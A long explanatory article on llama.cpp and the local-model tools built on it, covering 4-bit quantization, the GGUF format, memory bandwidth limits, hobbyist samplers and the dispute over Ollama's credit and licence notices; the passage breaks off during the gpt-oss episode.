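# The tools built on llama.cpp: Ollama, LM Studio, GPT4All, KoboldCpp and llamafile

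## How llama.cpp put a large language model on a laptop, 2022 to 2023

llama.cpp is an open-source program that runs large language models on ordinary computers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, and other developers soon built easier tools on it, among them Ollama, LM Studio, GPT4All, KoboldCpp and llamafile. With any of these a person can download a model and talk to it on a laptop. A model that runs this way, on the user's own machine and not on a company's servers, is a local model.

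A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Running the trained model to get output is called inference. The program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and starts again. Inference takes far less computing than training, but the machine still has to hold the weights where it can read them quickly.

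Memory was the first obstacle to running LLaMA, the family of models that Meta released in February 2023 in sizes of roughly 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion weights, on a home computer. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) a weight, the smallest model needs 14 GB of memory and the largest 130 GB, while most home graphics cards had much less than 14 GB. The software was a second obstacle. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls that Meta's code depended on PyTorch, a large Python framework, and required CUDA, NVIDIA's system for computing on its own graphics cards, which MacBooks don't have.

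### From a C exercise to llama.cpp

In September 2022 Gerganov began ggml, a small C library for the arithmetic of neural networks, though he had not set out to run language models. He wrote it partly for problems at work and partly, as he explains in *Become a sponsor to Georgi Gerganov*, to practise C. It is a tensor library, and a tensor is a grid of numbers, such as a table of weights. In March 2023 Gerganov told The Changelog, a podcast for programmers, that he had been a "non-AI-believer" when he began ggml and had wondered why people put so much effort into neural networks. He wanted a library that was strict about memory and could spread work over several processor cores, and he took inspiration from LibNC, a similar library by the French programmer Fabrice Bellard.

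To try ggml out, Gerganov used it to run GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, and posted the result online, where hardly anyone noticed. A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and Gerganov saw that his GPT-2 code already did about 90% of what Whisper needed. He then wrote whisper.cpp, which loads the weights that OpenAI published and does the same computation in C and C++ instead of Python. One of the podcast's hosts had transcribed an episode on a Mac in about 20 hours with OpenAI's version; whisper.cpp took four or five minutes. The comparison was not quite fair, because the host may have set up the Python version badly and, as Gerganov pointed out, that version used a search method that needed more computation by default. The hosts also greatly valued how easy whisper.cpp was to install, which required only copying the code and typing one command.

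Gerganov then did for LLaMA what he had done for Whisper. The first README, llama.cpp's *Create README.md*, describes the program as "hacked in an evening", which fits the file dates in llama.cpp (2023), from 20:56 to 23:46 on 10 March. The stated goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. Gerganov had tested only the 7-billion-parameter model, had no Windows version, suspected mistakes in the code that splits text into tokens, and warned that the output usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. The sample run in the README produced a token every 54.53 milliseconds, about 18 a second, on the laptop's CPU.

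Other people got llama.cpp working too. By the early hours of 11 March, Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model running on a MacBook Pro, and he moved up to the 13-billion-parameter model that morning.

### Four bits a weight

The saving in memory came from quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits at some cost in accuracy. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and 7 billion weights could not share the same 16 without a great loss of detail. llama.cpp therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own scale, so that the 16 values lie close together in a block of small weights and further apart in a block of large ones. In Q4_0, one of the simplest of these schemes, a block consists of 32 four-bit levels and one 16-bit scale, so each weight costs

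(32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits.

Seven billion weights then take about 3.9 GB instead of 14.

The rule for packing a block is short enough to follow by hand. In the source code of ggml it comes to this:

- scale = the weight furthest from zero, with its sign, divided by −8
- level = weight / scale + 8.5, with the fraction dropped and 15 as the maximum
- weight as read back = (level − 8) × scale

If the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.8, the scale is 0.1. A weight of 0.33 then gives 3.3 + 8.5 = 11.8, which the program stores as level 11 and later reads back as (11 − 8) × 0.1 = 0.3, an error of 0.03. If the block had contained a weight of −8, the scale would have been 1, and 0.33 would have come back as zero. The blocks are small so that one unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 31 other weights in its block.

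The March 2023 release seems to have stored each scale in 32 bits rather than 16, which makes 5 bits per weight. The 4,017 MB listed in the first README for the 7-billion-parameter model fits that figure. The formula for the scale must also have differed from the later one, since it left one of the 16 levels unused until llama.cpp's *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization*. The 16-bit scale arrived in May 2023 with llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0* (2023).

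Gerganov said in the first README that he did not know how much quantization reduced the quality of the generated text. By May the developers had measured the effect using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). In the table, F16 means unquantized 16-bit weights, and threads are tasks the processor runs in parallel.

| Model and type | Bits per weight | File size | Perplexity | Time per token, 4 threads | Time per token, 8 threads |
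|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, F16 | 16 | 13.0 GB | 5.9066 | 127 ms | 122 ms |
| 7B, Q8_0 | 8.5 | 6.7 GB | 5.9070 | 72 ms | 67 ms |
| 7B, Q5_0 | 5.5 | 4.3 GB | 5.9862 | 76 ms | 52 ms |
| 7B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 3.5 GB | 6.1565 | 55 ms | 43 ms |
| 13B, Q4_0 | 4.5 | 6.8 GB | 5.3860 | 103 ms | 73 ms |

(The files are a little smaller than the round figures above, because "7B" is really about 6.7 billion weights and the table appears to count in binary gigabytes.)

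The loss is too small to matter at 8 bits, while at 4.5 bits perplexity rises by about 4%. The 13-billion model at 4.5 bits takes roughly half the space of the 7-billion model at 16 bits and predicts text better, so a larger model with coarse weights can be the better choice for someone with a fixed amount of memory. These figures cover only one family of models, however, and perplexity is an average over a text, so it can miss damage to a particular skill such as arithmetic. Later versions of ggml added more elaborate types, which search for the scale that gives the smallest error instead of taking it from the largest weight.

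### Why size also sets speed

A smaller model is also a faster one. To produce a single token, the processor has to fetch nearly every weight from memory once, and on most home machines the fetching takes longer than the multiplying. That puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

where bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. At 100 GB a second, a 3.9 GB model can produce at most about 25 tokens a second and a 14 GB model about 7.

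The May 2023 table supports this. Doubling the threads from four to eight cut the 16-bit model's time per token only from 127 to 122 milliseconds, as expected if the processor was mostly waiting for memory. The extra threads helped more with Q4_0, cutting the time from 55 to 43 milliseconds, probably because the processor had less data to wait for and more arithmetic to do in unpacking it.

The ceiling applies to writing text. llama.cpp reads a prompt much faster because it handles many tokens in one batch, using a single pass over the weights for all of them. Mixture-of-experts models also write faster than their full file size would imply, because they contain many alternative groups of weights ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model needs memory for all its weights but runs at the speed of a smaller one.

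Graphics cards have their own memory, which is usually several times faster than the computer's ordinary memory but much smaller. llama.cpp later gained the ability to split a model between the two. A model consists of layers that run one after another (LLaMA 7B has 32), so the program can put as many layers as fit on the card and leave the rest in ordinary memory. This makes it possible to run a model too big for the card, but the layers in ordinary memory slow it down. For example, if the card's memory has a bandwidth of 400 GB a second and ordinary memory has 50, a 3.9 GB model can generate at most about 100 tokens a second entirely on the card and 13 entirely in ordinary memory. Split evenly, it can generate only 23, because the half in ordinary memory takes 39 of the 44 milliseconds that each token needs. This is why hobbyists care so much about whether a model fits on a given card.

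### GGUF, the single-file format

Updates to llama.cpp repeatedly made early model files unusable. Within days of the first release, users had to regenerate their files after a change that added support for the larger LLaMA models, according to the README, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*. In May, a switch to a 16-bit scale made existing Q4 and Q8 files unusable, about a week after another breaking change.

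Some of this came from improvements to quantization, but the layout of the files made it worse. ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification of the later format, explains that the old files stored a model's settings as a bare list of numbers. A program could identify a number as, say, the layer count only by its position in the list. Adding a setting moved every number after it, so older files no longer matched the layout the program was written to read. Nothing in the file identified the model's architecture (how its layers fit together) either, so a program could not give a sensible error message when it met an unfamiliar kind of model. Three formats were in use by mid-2023: GGML, which had no version number; GGMF, which added one; and GGJT, which arranged the weights so that the operating system could map the file into memory without copying it.

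GGUF replaced all three earlier formats in August 2023, the date given in *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. GGUF keeps most of GGJT's layout but labels every setting with a name and a type. The maximum length of text in a LLaMA model, for instance, is named "llama.context_length". A program looks up the names it needs and skips those it does not know, so developers can add settings without breaking old files.

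A GGUF file begins with these labelled settings, which include the architecture, the number and size of the layers, and the tokenizer, which is the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens. An index follows, giving the name, shape, quantization type and position of each tensor. The weights come last and make up nearly all of the file. The file often also includes a chat template, the pattern of text that marks who is speaking in the input to a chat model. A model trained on one pattern may answer badly when a program sends it another. This was still a problem in March 2026, when Gerganov, quoted by Willison, named chat templates and prompt construction among the main sources of trouble with local models.

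The developers wanted a single GGUF file to be enough to run a model, with no separate settings for the user to find or type in. This mattered more to the tools than any technical detail of the format, because once somebody had converted and quantized an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and put the file online, any program that could read GGUF could run it. Users could try the same file in several tools, and developers could build a better interface without first preparing a library of models.

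### The layers of the software

A GGUF file names the model's architecture but does not describe the computation, though the specification mentions adding such a description as a possible extension. Developers must write code for each architecture before llama.cpp can run it, so newly released models often don't work right away.

A question typed into one of these tools passes through the tool, llama.cpp and ggml. The user sees the tool, which is a chat window or a command, usually with a way to find and download models. Either the tool or llama.cpp puts the question into the model's chat template. llama.cpp, the inference engine, then turns the text into tokens and runs them through the model layer by layer, following the architecture named in the GGUF file. For each step it calls ggml, which does the multiplications and has separate code for different processors and graphics cards. llama.cpp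 uses the resulting scores to choose a token, then repeats the process while the tool displays the answer as it grows.

Programmers call a tool like this a wrapper, since it adds an interface, downloads or settings around an engine that other people wrote. They call the engine upstream and the wrapper downstream. Gerganov published ggml and llama.cpp under the MIT licence, which lets anyone build on the code, even for profit, if they keep its copyright and permission notice.

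## The tools and the hobbyists, 2023 to 2025

Early versions of llama.cpp suited people who were comfortable compiling code and typing commands. Within months, other programmers had built tools that removed most of that work, and a forum had formed around the tools' users.

### GPT4All, from model to desktop app

GPT4All began as a model. As Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) recount in *GPT4All*, the company Nomic AI spent a week in March 2023 collecting about a million questions and answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. After throwing out refusals, garbled text and very short answers, Nomic had 437,605 pairs left and used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, which means training an existing model a little further. The final training run took eight hours and cost about $100. Nomic also published a 4-bit version for ordinary computers, and within a week more than 20,000 people had starred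 the project on GitHub, the site where most open-source code is kept. (A star is a public bookmark.)

Meta licensed LLaMA only for research, so Nomic trained a second version of GPT4All on GPT-J, an older model that businesses could use. This version did not beat other open models. A third version did, but by then much richer organisations were releasing their own models, and users were asking Nomic for quantized copies of those. Nomic gave up competing on training and made GPT4All an easy way to run other people's models. By August 2023 it supported more than 35. The desktop app's most distinctive feature is LocalDocs, which searches a folder of the user's files for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt.

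Nomic AI's README, *GPT4All*, describes the project's Python version as a client built around llama.cpp. GPT4All has an MIT licence and Nomic has never formally closed it, but development seems to have stopped. Version 3.10.0 came out on 24 February 2025, and aifoss.dev's *GPT4All Review 2026* (2026) still listed it as the latest release fifteen months later, though it also said that the project "ships updates regularly". SourcePulse's undated profile, *gpt4all*, shows that the repository last changed five months earlier and had no proposed changes in the previous 30 days. Nomic's website still offers the app, next to an advertisement for the company's business platform.

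### KoboldCpp, for stories and role play

KoboldCpp also dates from the spring of 2023. Its developer, who goes by LostRuins, forked llama.cpp and combined it with the interface of KoboldAI, an older program for writing fiction with language models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of the forum r/LocalLLaMA, describes the fork as a response to updates that kept breaking people's setups. One of its selling points is compatibility with older models. According to LinuxLinks' *KoboldCpp*, it can read every past GGML and GGUF model file, including those that llama.cpp no longer accepts. KoboldCpp comes as a single program file that needs no installation, and it also generates images and speech.

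In November 2025 KoboldCpp added llama.cpp's own chat page as an option, with a note that it suits assistant-style use but that the older interface is still better for role play and stories. According to the project's README, which Novita AI reprints, KoboldCpp's own code is under the AGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version or runs one as a public service to share the source. The code taken from llama.cpp stays under the MIT licence.

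### LM Studio, a closed app on an open engine

LM Studio followed in May 2023. NeuronFeed's *Local AI for everyone*, a company profile, names Yagil Burowski, a former Apple engineer, as LM Studio's founder. Users can search for a model, download it and chat with it in one window. The app can also run a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a program written for OpenAI's service can use a model on the user's laptop instead.

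The blog post *LM Studio* (2025) explains that the app keeps its engines in separate packages. These include several builds of llama.cpp for different hardware and one engine based on MLX, Apple's library for its own chips. The app can therefore update llama.cpp to support newer models without a full reinstall.

The company behind LM Studio has published its developer kits and its MLX engine as open source but not the app, which llama.cpp's README lists as proprietary. llama.cpp's MIT licence permits this. Until July 2025 the app was free only for personal use, and businesses had to ask for a separate licence. LM Studio (2025) said it had set this rule soon after launch to keep its business options open, and that some teams had avoided the app rather than go through purchasing. Since 8 July 2025 anyone can use it at work for free, and companies can pay for extras such as control over which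 models their staff may run. The company has also added an AI agent and hosted models, but the 2026 releases still run llama.cpp, as the notes for version 0.4.21 on TechSpot show.

### Ollama and what `ollama run` does

Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released Ollama on 8 July 2023 under the MIT licence. They had previously made a graphical interface for Docker, a system that fetches a packaged program and starts it with one command, and Ollama does much the same for models. Typing `ollama run llama3.2` sets off these steps:

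1. The command passes the request to a server program on the same computer, which by default listens on port 11434 (a port is a numbered channel through which programs reach one another).
2. If the model is not already on the disk, the server looks up its name in Ollama's online registry. The user can add a tag after a colon to choose a size or a quantization, and otherwise gets a default.
3. The registry returns a list of files, and the server downloads them: the weights in GGUF, a chat template, default settings and the model's licence. It names each file after its hash, a long string computed from the contents, so it can detect a damaged download and need not store the same file twice.
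4. The server applies the model's settings and loads the weights, dividing them between the graphics card and ordinary memory if necessary.
5. The user types a question, and the answer appears as the engine produces it. Other programs can send questions to the same port.

The settings come from a Modelfile, a short text file modelled on Docker's. This one makes a variant of Llama 3.2 that picks its words less randomly and can take in 8,192 tokens at once:

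```
FROM llama3.2
PARAMETER temperature 0.3
PARAMETER num_ctx 8192
```

A second command, `ollama create`, turns the file into a new named model. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) examined the traces that local tools leave on a computer and found Ollama's models and logs in the `.ollama` folder in the user's home directory.

Ollama chooses the chat template and one of a dozen quantizations by default, so a newcomer doesn't have to learn about either. Users run into problems when they want something other than the defaults. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a 2026 blog post by Sleeping Robots, collects the complaints. It is openly hostile and sometimes overstates its case (it calls Ollama the first easy llama.cpp wrapper, though GPT4All and LM Studio came earlier), but its technical points are specific.

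One complaint is that Ollama stores models as files named by hash, which are hard to use from LM Studio or llama.cpp, so people who try several tools often keep two copies of the same large model. Sleeping Robots also quotes a user who says that changing one setting meant copying a model of 30 to 60 GB. Hashing should prevent such copying when the weights are already in Ollama's store, so this may have affected only imported files or certain versions.

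Chat templates caused a subtler problem. Model makers write them in the Jinja template language, and llama.cpp reads them directly from the GGUF file. Ollama, which is written in Go, used Go's template syntax instead and compared the file's template with a list of known templates. If none matched, it sent the user's text without a template, and people tended to blame the model for the poor answers.

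The registry also offered less choice. Ollama's staff had to package each new model, usually in just two quantizations, Q4_K_M and Q8_0. Ollama's conversion command could not make the 5-bit and 6-bit types that many hobbyists prefer.

By 2026 this last complaint mostly no longer applied, because Ollama had added a way to fetch almost any GGUF file straight from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with a command of the form `ollama run hf.co/name:quantization`. According to Sleeping Robots, files fetched this way still went into the hashed store and ran into the template problem. But the post predates Ollama's return to llama.cpp later that year, so its account of templates may be out of date.

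### The "deepseek-r1" that was not R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. At 4.5 bits a weight it would need about 377 GB of memory, far more than a home computer has. DeepSeek also released much smaller models, which it made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, a technique called distillation. It gave them names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

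Ollama listed R1 and the smaller distilled models together as "deepseek-r1". Anyone who typed `ollama run deepseek-r1` got a small distilled model, and Sleeping Robots describes many posts from people who believed they were running R1 at home and wondered why it was disappointing. Users opened two GitHub issues asking Ollama to separate the models, and Ollama closed both as duplicates. The command still ran a distilled model with 8 billion weights when Sleeping Robots described the problem.

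The blog suggests that Ollama wanted the downloads a famous name would bring, but offers no evidence. LM Studio also used the name loosely. One of its posts from the same period invited people to run "DeepSeek R1 models" on their own computers, though a later one called the 8-billion-parameter version distilled. Ollama's shorthand did more harm because the name was also the command, so a user could read about R1 and then chat with a different model without ever seeing the word "distill".

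### llamafile, a model and its program in one file

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, introduced llamafile in late 2023. A llamafile contains both the weights and the program that runs them, and the same file works on Windows, macOS and Linux. Windows reads its first bytes as the start of a program, while the other systems can run them as a script that starts the right code for the machine. Someone who keeps the file can run the model years later without having to find compatible versions of other software. The main drawback is that Windows cannot run a program larger than 4 GB, so bigger models need a separate weights file there. Mozilla's own code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as MIT.

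Because llamafile combined the program with the model, its modified copy of llama.cpp also fell out of date as the original changed. In version 0.10.0, released in March 2026, Mozilla's developers rebuilt llamafile around current llama.cpp to make its updates easier to follow. The announcement, *llamafile Reloaded*, lists support for recent models, images and tool calling (letting a model request actions from other software). Some features of the old version were still missing, and the developers had tested NVIDIA graphics cards only on Linux.

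### r/LocalLLaMA

People who use these tools meet on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum. According to *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (2024), it dates from March 2023 and ranked among the largest five percent of Reddit's forums within a year. Lee and colleagues report that it was in the top one percent by April 2025. Its stated subject was Meta's Llama, but members soon discussed other models too, including many they could not run at home.

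TokenFeed, a news digest, reports that membership later passed 500,000 and that jokes had begun to crowd out technical posts. The moderators responded by opening a server on the chat service Discord for quick questions and model testing. A former moderator had deleted the previous one.

Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read 134 threads closely. They chose threads with many comments and left out those about particular hardware, so the study covers arguments and shared projects better than the forum's everyday talk of graphics cards.

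The researchers often saw one member finish what another had started. When somebody released the fine-tuned model WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, other members donated computing time, trained versions of up to 30 billion weights and shared them in quantized form. Members also pooled their measurements of 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit models, and challenged authors who seemed to have picked flattering benchmarks.

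Quantized copies of a new model usually appear within hours, according to Sleeping Robots. In June 2025, Willison (2025) thought it worth noting that Mistral-Small 3.2 had been out for "a couple of hours" and still had no version for a Mac.

Some members make models too. In May 2023 JonDurbin (2023) posted a small model trained entirely on AI-generated text, saying the aim was to show how easily a small model could learn the style of a better one. The hobbyist inflatebot made the role-play model Mag Mell by merging existing models, which combines their weights without a full new training run. inflatebot recalls having "barely understood what a tensor was" at the time. Mag Mell had 100,000 downloads in its first year.

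The members whom Lee and colleagues quote give several reasons for going to this trouble. One used models in therapy work and needed patients' information to stay on the machine. Members also wanted control, since companies can change a hosted model without notice, and one said such changes had broken their work. Others wanted models that would not refuse to write horror or erotic role play, or enjoyed finding out how models worked.

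Running models locally is cheap for people who already own a good graphics card and have a lot of text to process, but expensive for those who only ask a few questions a day. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run constantly at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. Both can be right because the first figure leaves out the price of the hardware.

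### Two hobbyist inventions reach the engine

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, an independent researcher, devised two samplers, DRY and XTC. A sampler is the rule for choosing the next token from the model's scores. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") deals with loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage. Loops are common in small and heavily quantized models. The usual remedy lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, which also penalizes commas, line breaks and characters' names.

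DRY instead checks whether the latest few tokens have occurred in the same order before. If they have, it lowers the score of whichever token came next on that occasion, by

penalty = λ × b^(n − L)

where n is the length of the repeated sequence, L is the length at which penalties begin, and λ and b set the strength. With λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2, a two-token match costs 0.8. A five-token match costs 4.3, which makes the token's odds about 73 times worse, and a ten-token match costs 70, in effect a ban. Matching stops at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a story can still begin many lines with the same name.

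XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") is meant to make prose less dull. When at least two tokens each have a probability above some threshold, XTC sometimes removes all of them except the least likely. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the top three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 12%, with the other 18% spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. When XTC acts, it removes the first two, and the third rises from 12% to 12/30, or 40%. If only one token is above the threshold, as in the middle of a familiar name, XTC does nothing.

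Both methods spread through software before anyone had tested them in a controlled study. Weidmann wrote the original code. DRY was added in 2024 to llama.cpp and to text-generation-webui, a browser interface for local models. XTC was also added to both programs. Once a sampler is in llama.cpp, any tool built on llama.cpp can offer it.

In August 2026, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues reported experiments on DRY in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. They generated 16,566 texts with three small models and counted how often a new token extended a repetition of four or more tokens. The rate fell from 12.4% to 6.5% with DRY and to 8.3% with the usual repetition penalty. Random changes to the scores, applied as often as DRY acts, made almost no difference, so the reduction seems to come from DRY's matching.

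In *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), 150 paid raters compared pairs of stories from one model and preferred the XTC version for creativity 62.3% of the time. XTC lowered scores on an instruction-following test by at most 1.7 percentage points. Raising the temperature, the usual randomness setting, enough to get equally varied wording lowered them by 8.8 points.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (October 2026) traced a weakness in DRY to its matching, which restarts at each line break or quotation mark. A loop of short lines therefore never builds up a long match, and its penalty stays small. Of the loops that a model could not otherwise escape, 61% survived DRY if the longest stretch without a break was six tokens, but 0.2% did if it was eight. Adding a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions cut the loops in 1,800 structured texts from 167 to 34.

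The October paper also found that DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Weidmann and colleagues had seen no loss on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but they ran that test on only one model, with 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the smaller models most hobbyists use. A worked solution often has to repeat an expression exactly, so it seems sensible to switch DRY off for mathematics.

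### Was it a mass hobby?

The available figures differ by a factor of a hundred or so, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All: over 50,000 monthly users | August 2023 | Users who agreed to share usage data |
| GPT4All: over 77,000 stars | May 2026 | GitHub accounts that have bookmarked the project |
| r/LocalLLaMA: 61,408 commenters | March 2023 to January 2025 | Accounts that commented at least once, without bots |
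| r/LocalLLaMA: 500,000 members | 2025 | Accounts that joined, active or not |
| LM Studio: "millions of downloads" | July 2025 | Downloads, which can include several by one person |

GitHub stars are the least reliable measure of how much a tool is used. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded 73,252 stars for GPT4All, and the number rose by about 4,000 over the following year without a new release. GPT4All's user count is better evidence that people were running models, but it leaves out everyone who declined to share data, perhaps a large group because these hobbyists care so much about privacy.

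LM Studio's figure is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Around the release of version 0.3.0 in August 2024, its founder, Yagil, wrote that the app had "no telemetry whatsoever", meaning it sent no usage data to the company. If that remained true, the company could count downloads but only estimate how many people kept using the app. Some of those people used it at work rather than as a hobby.

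Downloads suggest that millions of people had tried a local model by 2025, so "mass hobby" was probably a fair description of that group. Far fewer people tested, tuned and argued in public. Even in the busy threads that Lee and colleagues sampled, the median participant left a single comment.

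## The dispute over credit, 2024 to spring 2026

Many people used Ollama without knowing that it relied largely on llama.cpp. From early 2024, other users complained about this on GitHub, r/LocalLLaMA and Hacker News. The dispute mixed up three questions: whether Ollama complied with llama.cpp's licence, whether it gave Gerganov's project fair credit in public, and whether it was right to build its own engine.

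### The missing licence notice

The MIT licence's one condition is that the copyright notice and the licence text be "included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". llama.cpp's notice names "The ggml authors" as the copyright holders. Ollama's own MIT licence has a different copyright line, so its licence file cannot replace llama.cpp's.

In early 2024 a user opened issue 3185 in Ollama's GitHub repository, reporting that the binaries, the ready-to-run programs that most people download, did not include license notices. According to Sleeping Robots, Ollama's maintainers did not respond for more than 400 days. *Ollama doesn't distribute notice licenses in its release artifacts*, a forum post by the Indian open-source group FOSS United, takes its title from the issue.

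In May 2025 the issue reached Hacker News, in a discussion preserved on frontpage, a mirror of the site. Ollama's defenders replied, correctly, that its source repository contained llama.cpp's licence. A script that Ollama's developers revised in late 2024 also copied the full licence, including the line naming the ggml authors, to the top of most files taken from llama.cpp. But people who download only the finished program never see those files.

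The defenders also pointed out that the MIT licence does not mention binaries, that no court has ruled on the wording, and that many projects on GitHub leave the notices out. One cited Debian, a Linux distribution known for its care over licences, which does not put notices in the programs it compiles. Another replied that Debian instead puts a copyright file in each package. Some commenters had prepared such files at work, and others pointed to the licence pages in the menus of phones and game consoles.

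The critics' reading seems better, since a compiled program is still a copy of the code, and one extra text file would have met the condition. The breach was minor and common. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and posts as antirez, thought Ollama should credit Gerganov more but saw no serious licensing problem.

Ollama had still not added the licence file more than a year after the issue. Its release script for version 0.9.0, from 2025, puts the program and its libraries in the Linux downloads, but no licence file. It is unclear whether later versions corrected this. llama.cpp's developers used to put separate licence files beside their own programs. In about January 2026, *common : add --license to display embedded licenses* built the licence texts into the programs and added a command to display them.

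### What the README showed

Sleeping Robots accuses Ollama of leaving llama.cpp out of its README for over a year. Old versions of the file show a shorter gap, but they also show that Ollama removed earlier mentions of llama.cpp. The README that Ollama (2023) published with version 0.0.1 on 7 July 2023 opens with "Run large language models with llama.cpp" and later describes the server as "powered by llama.cpp". Both phrases were still in the README on 18 July. The file's line-by-line history in Ollama (2023) dates a new opening, "Run, create, and share large language models (LLMs)", to 20 July. By 21 July, the README for version 0.0.11 no longer mentioned llama.cpp.

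llama.cpp was also missing from Ollama's READMEs of 10 March and 14 April 2024. By 10 May, the README included "llama.cpp project founded by Georgi Gerganov" (Ollama, 2024). If no version in between restored the name, the gap lasted about nine months. That is less than the essay alleges, but the developers had credited llama.cpp in the first line of the page and then removed it, so they can hardly have forgotten where their engine came from. A change of marketing may explain the new opening, but not why they kept no mention further down.

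The line returned after users asked for it. In April 2024 a user opened issue 3697, requesting an acknowledgement of llama.cpp, and within hours another user submitted pull request 3700, a proposed change to the project's files. Sleeping Robots quotes the Ollama team's reply that they spent much of their time "fixing and patching" llama.cpp and would move over time to "more systematically built engines". Michael Chiang, one of Ollama's founders, then added the single line. The essay says this happened "eventually", but the dates of the README versions show that it took a few weeks at most.

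Chiang put the line under the heading "Supported backends", as if llama.cpp were one of several engines, although Ollama then depended on it entirely. The line was also easy to miss, because in Ollama's README from early 2025 it comes near the end of a very long page, after well over a hundred programs that work with Ollama. Ollama (2026), the README of 12 June, has the same words above the list of programs. Ollama thanked Gerganov and llama.cpp's maintainers more fully that year in *Improved performance and model support with GGUF*.

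Other projects gave credit more readily. llamafile's licence file names the llama.cpp authors, and llama.cpp's README asks any interface seeking a place in its list to state clearly that it depends on llama.cpp. Critics also cited RamaLama, Red Hat's tool for running models in containers, as a better example because it has a prominent section thanking the projects it uses. One commenter in the May 2025 thread objected that this section did not name the copyright holder either, so it would not satisfy the licence. Ollama, by contrast, had the correct legal notice on the copied files in its source code but gave hardly any credit where users would look.

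### Ollama's own engine

In May 2025 Ollama announced its own engine. It still used ggml for the arithmetic, but Ollama's developers now wrote the code for each model architecture, mostly in Go, instead of taking it from llama.cpp. In the announcement, Ollama thanked the GGML team and said that direct access to ggml let it support "harder model architectures". Ollama particularly wanted to support models that could take images as well as text.

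Commenting on *Ollama's new engine for multimodal models*, a link that LorenDB (2025) had posted, Willison thought it made sense for Ollama to be in charge of its "own destiny", but found the timing a little surprising because llama.cpp had just added image support too.

In August 2025 a researcher gave a fuller, second-hand explanation on Hacker News, based on a conversation of about ten minutes with Ollama's staff at ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to this account, Ollama had tried staying on a fixed version of llama.cpp, but each new model required an update, and updates kept breaking older models that business partners relied on. One failure was so bad that the staff decided to write their own engine, though the researcher could not remember which failure it was. The problem is plausible, since llama.cpp's developers had often broken old model files in 2023, but the story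 is weak evidence that it was serious enough to justify a new engine.

Critics asked why Ollama could not stay on a tested version of llama.cpp and report any faults to the llama.cpp developers. A single old version would not run new models, so some suggested shipping several versions and choosing one for each model. One user listed two llama.cpp files totalling about 7.5 MB, compared with around 700 MB for Ollama's Windows download. This understated the size of llama.cpp, because the user listed only files with "llama" in their names and so left out the ggml libraries, whose versions for graphics cards can be far larger. Another commenter expected that maintaining several engines would be miserable.

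Even so, Ollama's solution also required a lot of maintenance. For every new architecture, its developers had to repeat work that llama.cpp's contributors were already doing, and they could no longer adopt llama.cpp's fixes unchanged. Sleeping Robots reports crashes, failures with images and broken structured output (answers forced into a fixed format such as JSON) in models that worked in llama.cpp. The evidence on structured output is mixed. A commenter in the August thread had assumed that Ollama lacked the feature, and others replied that it had supported it for months.

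Ollama continued to include a copy of llama.cpp and used it to run models that its own engine did not support. Commenters said, for example, that the quickest way to run IBM's new models in Ollama was to update that copy, with support in the new engine to follow. Files from Ollama (2026) show that llama.cpp was still in the source code in April, two months after the developers updated it and then reversed the update. In Ollama's notes for developers from February 2026, the team says that it keeps a small set of its own changes to llama.cpp and ggml and generally tries to contribute changes back.

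### The gpt-oss episode

The new engine had a public test in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. Most of their weights came in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. The models also used attention sinks. Attention is the step in which a model calculates how much each earlier token matters to the next one, and a sink lets it assign part of that attention to no token. ggml needed new code for both features. Ollama and llama.cpp each wrote their own so that they could run the models on the day of release.

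Gerganov read Ollama's changes to ggml and criticised them in a GitHub thread, which commenters quoted on Hacker News. He wrote that the MXFP4 kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on a particular processor) had "too much branching", that the implementation of attention sinks was "really inefficient", and that he expected the performance to be "quite bad". Code that branches keeps choosing between alternative paths, which is slow on a graphics card because the card works best when it does the same thing to many numbers at once.

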